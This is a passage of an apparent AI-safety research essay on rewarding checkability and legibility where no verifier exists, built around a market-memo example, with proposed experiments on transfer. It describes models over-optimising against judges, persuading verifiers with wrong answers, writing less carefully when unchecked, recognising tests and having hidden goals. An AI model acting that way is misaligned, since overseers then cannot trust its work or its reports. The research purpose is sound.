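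*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis that models over-optimise when the reward cannot reliably distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. Training on market memos would probably run into this problem early. Nearly all of a capable model's memos will be fluent and well organised, so they will differ in whether their premises are true, which is what the judge is least able to assess.

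### Ranking a model's own attempts

Judging which of two responses is better can be easier than scoring either one. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, a model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared them in pairs and picked the winner. With GPT-5.2 as the outside judge, the chosen stories beat single attempts more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. The researchers concluded that a model can recognise better writing than it usually produces.

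They built a reward on this. A frozen copy of the starting model compares eight responses to the same prompt in pairs, on one criterion at a time, and each response's score is the fraction of the other seven it beats. The researchers add a criterion every 100 training steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the older ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria each older one gets 1/8. They chose the 100-step interval after training models on one criterion alone. Those models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

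Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's story to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench the method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric with absolute scores. But the researchers drew their 13 health criteria from the benchmark's own rubrics, so the training rewarded much the same things as the test. *Writing-Zero*, a 2025 method for training models to write, also relies on comparisons. It uses a strong response from the same batch as a temporary reference and rewards the others by how they compare with it.

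Ranking sets no minimum standard, which matters more for a memo than for a story. If all eight memos wrongly assume that competitors will keep their prices up, the most skilfully argued one can still rank first and earn the full reward. If one memo gets the competitors right, it wins only if the judge, a copy of the same model from before training, catches the error the model made in the other seven.

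The health results suggest that ranking helps least when criteria are easy to check. The health criteria were often concrete, such as whether the response lists all the side effects of a treatment, and adding criteria in stages with absolute scores did almost as well (13.4%) as the full method with rankings. Ranking mattered more for criteria that depend on taste, such as whether a story has a clear plot.

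### Judges that prefer the model's prose

The expert's short summary lost marks for leaving out routine detail, and judges mark real experts down in much the same way. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed one section from published computer-science papers and asked models to write the missing section at about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both writers and judges. When a judge compared the two sections directly, it chose the model's 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a standard model-written rubric, the model's section scored higher every time.

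The rubrics mostly listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so they rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper and penalised human authors for details they had deliberately left out. Training a model against such a judge would push it further towards summarising the whole paper.

As a remedy, the researchers used published human writing as the standard. They paired expert-written sections with model-written ones and had another model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for producing rubrics, so that the experts would score higher. On held-out papers, the average score gap went from 4.2 points in the model's favour to 2.76 points in the experts' favour. The new rubrics rewarded focus, selection and economy.

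They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on rubrics of this kind. Its score on paper sections rose from 8.1 to 9.6, on a scale where the human authors score 10. Claude 5.5 Opus scored 9.4, but the trained model had trained on two of the three sets of rubrics used in that test. In a blind comparison on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the original model's by 16 to 2. For stories the result was 19 to 1. On Wikipedia sections, the model's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers think the judge used in training was too weak.

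This training signal is easy to get because published expert writing is plentiful. An appliance company or its consultants might have hundreds of old memos by experienced analysts. But the label shows who wrote a memo, not whether its forecasts came true, and a learned rubric could favour memos that merely sound like an experienced analyst's. Li and colleagues told the rewriting model to widen the gap through real differences in quality, not superficial signs, but they did not test whether the trained model's errors were easier to find. Concise writing may even be less useful to weaker readers. In Roytburg's study, weak models had to continue other models' reasoning, and the most concise models were among the least useful to them.

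### The probability of a known answer

Sometimes a reference answer exists but a program cannot match responses to it, for example because the answer is a sentence and people can word it in many ways. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, handle such cases without a verifier. The model writes its reasoning and an answer. The researchers then replace its answer with the reference answer and measure how probable the model finds each token of the reference, given the reasoning it has just written. The reward is the average:

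$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i \in y^*} p_i, \qquad \hat r = \text{clip}(r - r')$$

Here *p_i* is the probability of token *i* of the reference answer *y\**, and *r′* is the same average when the model has not reasoned. Subtracting *r′* removes credit for answers the model would have guessed anyway, and clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Averaging the token probabilities matters because one unexpected synonym can make their product much smaller. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times larger but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. Using the overall likelihood of the answer instead of the average lowered the score on one science benchmark from 55.4 to 33.5.

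Training Qwen2.5-7B with the probability reward on 77,000 prompts, with the mathematics removed, raised its average on four general benchmarks from 44.9 to 56.1, compared with 54.7 for training with rule-based verifiers on the same kind of data. Its mathematics scores rose too. The probability reward also separated right from wrong answers, as labelled by people on a sample of answers to general questions, better than either the rules or a specially trained verifier.

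"Without verifiers" in the paper's title means that no program or model compares answers, though the method still needs a reference answer for every prompt. For a market memo, a developer could use an experienced analyst's recommendation as the reference, but the model would then earn reward for reasoning towards the analyst's view, including the analyst's mistakes.

The signal also does little for legibility. The model is rewarded for reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable to itself, whether or not anyone else could follow it. In effect, the reader is as capable as the writer. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the prover's solutions became accurate but illegible.

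### Models that check their own proofs

A written proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier to find faults in written proofs, using proofs that experts had scored. The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own proofs, and received a higher reward when its assessment agreed with the verifier's. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, using a great deal of computing at test time.

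Among these signals, self-assessment comes closest to rewarding a model for exposing its own errors. If step 4 of a proof has a gap that the verifier would detect, the model earns more reward by reporting the gap than by claiming that the proof is complete. But reporting a gap that the verifier would miss lowers the reward, because the model's assessment then disagrees with the verifier's.

For proofs, experts can find out how often this happens by grading a sample. For the market memo, a developer could ask the model to rate its confidence in each premise and reward it for agreeing with a judge. But if the judge finds it plausible that competitors will keep their prices up, the model gets a higher reward for expressing confidence than for a well-founded doubt.

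### Persuasion and agreement

The remaining signals are persuasion and whether a model's separate attempts agree. Neither needs experts, rubrics or reference answers. Rewarding persuasion alone failed in Kirchner's experiment because the prover found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

Rewarding agreement works better, at least on mathematics. A method called TTRL has a model answer each problem several times, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it. Yu and colleagues report that a Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way, without being given the correct answers, scored 82.1 on a set of competition problems, against 63.0 for the base model. It had trained on those same problems, which probably helped, but its average on the four general benchmarks also rose, from 44.9 to 50.5.

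Majority voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. If a model makes five independent attempts at a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each attempt has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time, and rewarding it trains the model towards the wrong answer. In practice, attempts by one model are not independent, because they share the same training and so many of the same mistakes. On a mathematics problem, careless errors often lead to different wrong answers, so the right answer can win the vote without an outright majority. The question "Will competitors cut their prices?" has only two answers, so wrong attempts always agree. If the model has read mostly about markets where prices held steady, all five attempts may wrongly answer no.

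A verifier that accepts whatever conclusion the attempts agree on is unsound, because it accepts every mistake they share. It also scores only the conclusion, so an illegible memo gets the same reward as a clear one. Requiring the memo to be convincing as well would not remove the shared mistake. A judge trained on similar text would probably find the mistaken premise plausible, and the model would get more practice defending it with each attempt.

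Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If three memos forecast steady prices and two forecast a price war, at least two of the five are wrong. The owners would not know which memos to believe, but they would know that the price forecast needs a closer look.

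## Experiments that could settle the question

An experimenter can measure whether legibility carries over to a new domain only if someone can tell right work from wrong in that domain. To count the errors readers miss in a hundred market memos, for example, she has to know where the errors are, which requires some kind of verifier. So any domain where she can run the test has a verifier, at least by the time of the test.

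Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* discusses how to measure whether AI assistance helps people evaluate AI work. He asks for test tasks that are too difficult for people to judge unaided, have some ground truth for scoring the judgments, and come from the real world, so that the results do not depend on something artificial. These properties conflict because a real task that people cannot evaluate usually has no ground truth. The market memo is an example of such a task. School mathematics has an answer key, but most adults can solve the problems themselves.

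The five designs below get around the conflict by keeping existing answers out of the training, creating a known error, or waiting for events to happen. All of them need comparison models that start from the same point as the checkability-trained model. One should be trained on the same problems for correct answers alone, and another on ordinary instructions and replies.

### Withholding whole subjects

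A developer with answer keys for mathematics, logic puzzles, programming, chemistry and reading comprehension could run checkability training on only the first two. No one would use the other three keys to train the prover or the verifier, to decide when to stop a round, or to choose between versions of the method. After training, the developer would use those keys to sort the models' solutions in the withheld subjects into right and wrong. Weaker checkers without the keys would then judge equal numbers of each.

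The checkers should include both the small verifier used in training and outsiders, such as people or a different small model. If only the outsiders get better at judging chemistry answers, the prover's way of writing has carried over but the verifier's skill has not. The developer should also tell the prover to be sneaky in chemistry, arguing convincingly for wrong answers, to test soundness there.

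The result can be expressed as a single fraction, the gain in a withheld subject divided by the gain in mathematics. If training raises the checkers' accuracy from 60% to 75% in mathematics and from 58% to 64% in chemistry, 6 of the 15 points, or 40% of the gain, have carried over. A gain in the withheld subjects would be evidence for transfer if neither comparison model matched it. The evidence would count against transfer if accuracy improved in mathematics but not in the withheld subjects, or if checkers accepted more solutions, both right and wrong.

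A checker who already knows some chemistry can score well without reading the solution. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026) gave one model's written reasoning to other models and found that they reached the same conclusion at least 80.5% of the time on every benchmark. But most of these models could answer the majority of the science and common-sense questions on their own. To remove this effect, the developer can first ask each checker the questions without solutions and keep only those it gets wrong.

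Each subject also needs its own baseline. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro question GPT-5.5 about its answers to 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and sorted the answers into a high-confidence group and the rest. In mathematics, 76.7% of the high-confidence answers were right, against 27.6% of the others, a gap of 49.1 points. In the humanities and social sciences the gap was 24.1 points. In engineering, the high-confidence answers were right less often than the others, by 24.3 points, though there were only 25 engineering questions. These differences existed without any checkability training, so an experimenter who compared subjects only after training could mistake them for its effect.

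Experiments need to test models on new questions as well as new subjects, because accuracy on the training questions can rise whether or not the gain carries over to new ones. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) used a verifier's judgments to train models that read both images and text. For one model on the MMMU benchmark, accuracy rose by 3.8 points on the training questions but fell by 0.8 points on held-back questions. On the MathVista benchmark, the same method raised accuracy on held-back questions by 8 points.

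No published study appears to have run this design with checkability training, though Bakker and Anwar came closest with a different method. They first rewarded a model for keeping its reasoning short on graduate-level science questions, then applied their repair training on the same questions. A judge model rated the reasoning on the 0-to-4 scales for coverage and legibility that Emmons and colleagues had proposed. The repair recovered 56.3% of the lost rating on other science questions, 42.4% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and 23.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The repair training used no answer keys and no questions from MMLU-Pro or AIME.

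The effects are small. The rating on AIME had dropped only from 3.87 to 3.63, and the repair restored about 0.06 points of that. The damage had spread more readily than the repair. Shortening the reasoning on science questions lowered the AIME rating about three quarters as much as the science rating. A writing habit did carry over from one subject to another here, but the habit was leaving things out, which is probably easier to pick up than exposing errors. The ratings also don't measure whether anyone could find a mistake in the reasoning.

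A second study needs only one more test to fit the design. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition problems together with a frozen copy of its earlier self. A coin flip decided which model wrote each word, and the reward depended on whether their joint answer was right. When the two models alternated by reasoning step after training, the jointly trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score, compared with 94.3% for a model trained alone. All four test sets were mathematics. Giving the same pair logic puzzles or chemistry questions would show whether the trained model stays easy for its weaker partner to work with outside mathematics, and would take no new training. But Jiao and colleagues caution that joint success does not prove that the weaker model understands the stronger one, which may be correcting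 the weaker model's mistakes.

### More subjects, the same amount of data

If legibility carries over to chemistry after training on mathematics and logic, it may carry over further after training on six subjects. To test this, a developer could vary the number of training subjects and measure checkability in the same withheld subjects each time.

The total number of training problems has to stay fixed, or a model trained on six subjects will also have trained on more problems. *Where and What to Reward* likewise kept the number of prompts the same in every run. The choice of subjects matters too, because one helpful subject could improve the results of every combination that includes it. With six subjects available, the developer could train on one, two, four or all six, and draw six different combinations at each of the first three sizes. Three random seeds for each combination would bring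 the total to 57 training runs.

She would then plot the gain in the withheld subjects against the number of training subjects. If the gain were 2 points after one subject, 5 after two, 9 after four and 12 after six, variety would be helping, and more subjects would be worth adding. Gains of 4, 5, 5 and 5 would suggest that most of what transfers comes from the first subject, and that collecting more answer keys will not extend the gain to the market memo.

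The closest study, *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models with verifiable rewards on different mixtures of data. The researchers then added hints to test questions and asked a monitor to tell from the models' reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score, from 0 to 1, is the rate at which the monitor spotted a hint's influence multiplied by the rate at which it recognised that there was none. The table shows the average gain on science, programming and general-knowledge questions. The second column measures the gain from the best score in the first 300 training steps.

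| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Training on all four kinds of data produced the largest total gain, and its advantage appeared mostly in the later steps. But instruction-following data alone produced a larger gain than the other three kinds together, so which kinds were used mattered at least as much as how many. Training on science alone made the larger of the two models harder to monitor on programming questions. The mixture also contained more data than any single kind. Holding the total amount of data fixed would remove this flaw. The score also measures monitorability rather than checkability.

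The withheld subjects should lie at different distances from the training subjects, because a gain may shrink with distance. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) trained a model on grade-school problems, checking the reasoning as well as the answer. The model's accuracy on harder competition problems rose from 45.5% to 51.2%, but geometry and combinatorics gained less than algebra and number theory. The researchers think that checking arithmetic gives less guidance there. These results cover only accuracy within mathematics. If legibility behaves similarly, an average over withheld subjects would hide how the gain falls with distance, which matters most for judging how much of it might carry over to writing without a verifier, such as a memo.

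### Saying whether anyone will check

The first two designs use tasks that look gradable, so a model that writes legibly only on such tasks could do well in both. The third design gives a model the same task with three versions of the prompt, which differ only in what they tell the model about checking. One version of the memo request tells the model that an expert will compare every claim with company records. Another tells it that the memo will go into an archive and that nobody will review it. The third version, for comparison, asks only for care.

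Cues that an answer will be checked can be less explicit. The developer might ask the model to put its recommendation in a box, as mathematics prompts do, or attach a marking scheme. A box tests whether the model has learned to associate a format with grading, which it could have done even if it doesn't respond to being told about a check.

The outcome to measure is the share of errors in the memos that readers find. If they find 80% under the expert cue and 79% under the archive cue, the cue makes almost no difference. If they find 80% and 65%, the model writes more legibly when the cue implies that someone will check the memo. The comparison models need the same cues, because any model might write a sloppier memo for an archive. Only a larger drop in the checkability-trained model than in the comparison models would suggest that the training had taught it to distinguish the two situations.

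Researchers may also want to know whether a model's reasoning gives the cue away. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, worked out how much a paired experiment can establish about this. Suppose a model overstates its evidence in 60% of memos under the archive cue and in 20% without it. Some of the memos written under the cue would have overstated the evidence anyway, and nobody can tell which. Write *p*₁ and *p*₀ for the two rates. The share of overstated memos that the cue caused is then at least

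$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.6 - 0.2}{0.6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If a monitor reading the reasoning detects the cue's influence in half of the overstated memos, its detection rate *r* for those that the cue caused must lie between two limits:

$$\frac{0.5 + R - 1}{R} \le r \le \frac{0.5}{R}, \qquad \text{that is,} \quad 0.25 \le r \le 0.75$$

The upper limit assumes that every detection was in a memo the cue had changed, and the lower limit assumes that as many detections as possible were in memos it had not changed. Adding memos would not narrow the range, but a lower rate of overstatement without the cue would. If the model never overstated its evidence without the cue, both limits would equal 0.5.

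An earlier, widely used score takes only the upper limit, which can make a training method look better than it is. Fu and colleagues trained models on pairs of prompts with and without an added influence, then tested them on twelve other tasks. Both scores generally rose. But for one model on logic questions with a suggested answer, the score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points while the one based on the lower limit fell by 6.22.

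The study's influences were extra evidence, suggested answers, pressure to underperform and incentives to deceive. None involved telling the model whether anyone would check its work, so the study provides a method for this experiment but no result. Neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Kim and Lee varied whether the prover expected its work to be checked.

### Planting errors in real memos

An experimenter who doesn't know whether a memo is right can still add a flaw she knows about. Leike recommends this method in his talk and calls it a randomised controlled trial with perturbed answers. The experimenter takes a real request and a real response, introduces a flaw into the response, and shows each evaluator either the original or the flawed version. The flaw can be subtle enough to be hard to find, and its known position serves as ground truth.

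The original market memo might report that two of the three established firms cut their prices when an earlier rival entered Brazil. The altered version would report that none of them did, and its forecast of stable prices would follow from that claim. Nobody knows whether the forecast will come true, but the altered premise is false either way.

One test of transfer has the checkability-trained model and a comparison model write market memos in response to the same requests. A human or model editor plants one serious error in half of each model's memos and carries it through to the conclusion. Experts on the market then review a random selection of the memos, with a fixed time for each and access to the trade press. They must point to the faulty sentence, because an expert who only says something is wrong could be guessing. If they find clearly more of the errors in the trained model's memos,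 without more false alarms on the sound ones, legibility has carried over to a task that no grader can score as a whole. An equal rate would count against transfer, and a lower rate would mean that the training had made the memos harder to check.

The number of memos needed follows from the size of the difference the experimenter wants to detect. Suppose experts find 80% of the errors in the trained model's memos and 65% in the comparison model's. She wants to accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting this one if it exists. The standard formula for the number of memos with errors in each group is

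$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The two *z* values come from the normal distribution and express the accepted risks. They are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. The bracket measures the random variation in the two rates, and here it is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.3875. So

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.3875}{0.15^2} \approx 135.2$$

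which rounds up to 136. A version of the formula that pools the two rates when estimating chance variation gives 138. The calculation is the same if the training lowers the rate from 80% to 65%. Smaller differences need many more memos.

| Share of errors found in the two groups | Memos with errors per group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 65% | 136 |
| 80% and 70% | 291 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,091 |

The first row requires 544 memos in total, half of them sound and half flawed. At 40 minutes each, that is about 360 hours of expert time, which an AI company could afford. The third row would take about 2,900 hours. A small team may only be able to manage 30 memos per group. An experiment of that size would usually miss a 15-point difference, so finding no difference would be weak evidence about transfer.

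The formula assumes independent readings. If four experts read every memo, their verdicts on the same memo will tend to agree, because some errors are easier to see. With a correlation of 0.3 between those verdicts, each group needs about 260 readings instead of 136, but only 65 flawed memos. This may be worthwhile if realistic memos are harder to get than readers. Combining this design with the cues about checking requires a larger sample. To detect that the trained model falls from 80% to 65% under the archive cue while the comparison model stays at 65% under both cues, the experimenter needs 294 flawed memos in each of four groups.

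The main objection to planted errors, raised by a member of Leike's audience, is that evaluators may learn to detect the editing instead of the flaw. Leike agreed that removing such clues could be difficult. The risk grows when a model helps the evaluator, since it may recognise the kind of text models produce when asked to insert a mistake. To reduce this risk, the editor can make a harmless change of similar size in every sound memo, so that both versions show signs of editing. When Roytburg and colleagues inserted errors into reasoning, they kept the length within 15% of the original and discarded versions containing words such as "error" or "incorrect".

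Planted errors may also be easier to find than a model's own. In the Roytburg study, a small monitor reading mathematics by GPT-OSS-120B had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.832 on inserted errors and 0.470 on natural ones. The natural errors occurred on harder problems, which probably explains some of the drop. One partial remedy, described by Leike, is to have people inspect the flawed versions first and keep only those whose flaws they miss. The experimenter could also collect mistakes that experts have found in real memos and plant errors of the same kinds.

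Leike reports an earlier use of the method with people. Evaluators looked for flaws in summaries written by a model, summaries written by a person, and summaries in which a person had planted a subtle flaw. They found more flaws in all three kinds when they also had critiques written by a model. A test of transfer would vary the writer's training instead of the help that readers received.

The experiment can copy much of its procedure from the main human study by Kirchner and colleagues, who assigned solutions to contractors at random, paid for completed work, and limited each person to four hours to reduce the effects of learning and fatigue. Only the study's 45-second limit would make no sense for a memo.

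### Waiting for the outcome

Planting works for premises that someone can show to be false today, but forecasts can be graded only after the outcome is known. In the fifth design, both models write forecasts with their reasons on questions that will be settled within a few months, such as whether a named retailer will raise the price of its cheapest blender by December. Readers see a forecast and its reasons and estimate how likely it is to come true, and the experimenter records their estimates before anyone knows the outcome.

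If legibility carries over to forecasting, the trained model's reasons should help readers doubt the forecasts that fail more than the ones that succeed. More accurate forecasts, like better memos, would not in themselves be evidence of legibility. Some readers should see the forecasts alone, to show what difference the reasons make. Evidence for transfer would be, for example, that readers who see the reasons reject 55% of the trained model's failed forecasts and 40% of the comparison model's, while rejecting successful forecasts at the same rate for both models. If the trained model's reasons made readers more confident in failed and successful forecasts alike, the training would only have made the forecasts more persuasive.

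The formula from the memo experiment requires 171 failed forecasts per group to detect a difference between 40% and 55%. If 30% of the forecasts fail, each model has to write 570. The questions must also be varied, because one recession could make a hundred retail forecasts fail together, and those failures would count as little more than one observation.

Experimenters can shorten the wait for forecasts to resolve by using questions about past events, as long as the events took place after the models' training data ended and neither the models nor the readers can look up the outcomes. A model that has read even one later news story about an event will seem to forecast it well, but any forecasting rationale it gives won't be the real basis for its answer.

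Whole strategies are harder to grade, because a company that enters Brazil never learns what expanding at home would have earned. Some businesses can try both options, though. A chain with 200 shops could follow the trained model's pricing memo in a random half of them and keep its old prices in the rest. After a season, the chain would know whether the memo's central claim was right, and the experimenter could compare the result with what the managers thought of the memo when they read it. But each trial grades only one memo, so a useful sample would need many chains or many separate decisions.

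Neither of the two checkability-training studies included forecasts or strategy memos. Kirchner and colleagues would like to extend the method to fuzzier domains, such as data on human preferences, but they still require a finite set of final labels. A forecast of sales by December would meet that condition, but the choice between Brazil and home would not.

### What would still escape measurement

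A model might treat a withheld-answer test as gradable, because a chemistry question with one numerical answer looks like something a grader can score even if the developer hides the key during training. A model that is legible only on tasks that look gradable would pass the first design and produce a rising curve in the second, but it might still write careless memos. Leike describes a version of this worry, in which a system understands better than its overseers which tasks they can evaluate and does what it wants on the rest. He says he does not know how to reliably establish which tasks they can evaluate.

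Memos with planted errors look more like ordinary work, but the model may recognise the experiment, as some models recognise tests. Random audits reduce this risk. The appliance company could request memos in the normal course of business and pick a few at random for expert review only after the model has written them. The requests for the reviewed memos would then look like all the others, so the review would give a fair estimate for memos of that kind. The model could still learn that people sometimes review market memos but never review some other kind of work.

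Some work never produces an outcome that shows whether it was correct. If a safety assessment concludes that an AI system has no hidden goal, and the system never visibly misbehaves, developers will not learn whether the assessment was right or the goal stayed hidden. Experimenters can plant a false claim about a test result in such an assessment and see whether readers notice it. They can also train a small model to have a hidden goal and test whether readers of a report on it reach the right verdict. Both experiments would provide evidence only about errors that somebody knew how to create. The first could not include an error that every expert would overlook, because nobody would think to plant it.

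Leike gives economic policy as another case, and says he does not know whether anyone has a good system for working out which policies are good. Historians and economists argue about past policies, so an experimenter could ask them to grade a model's advice about those policies. Their grades would reflect their professions' beliefs, including the mistaken ones.
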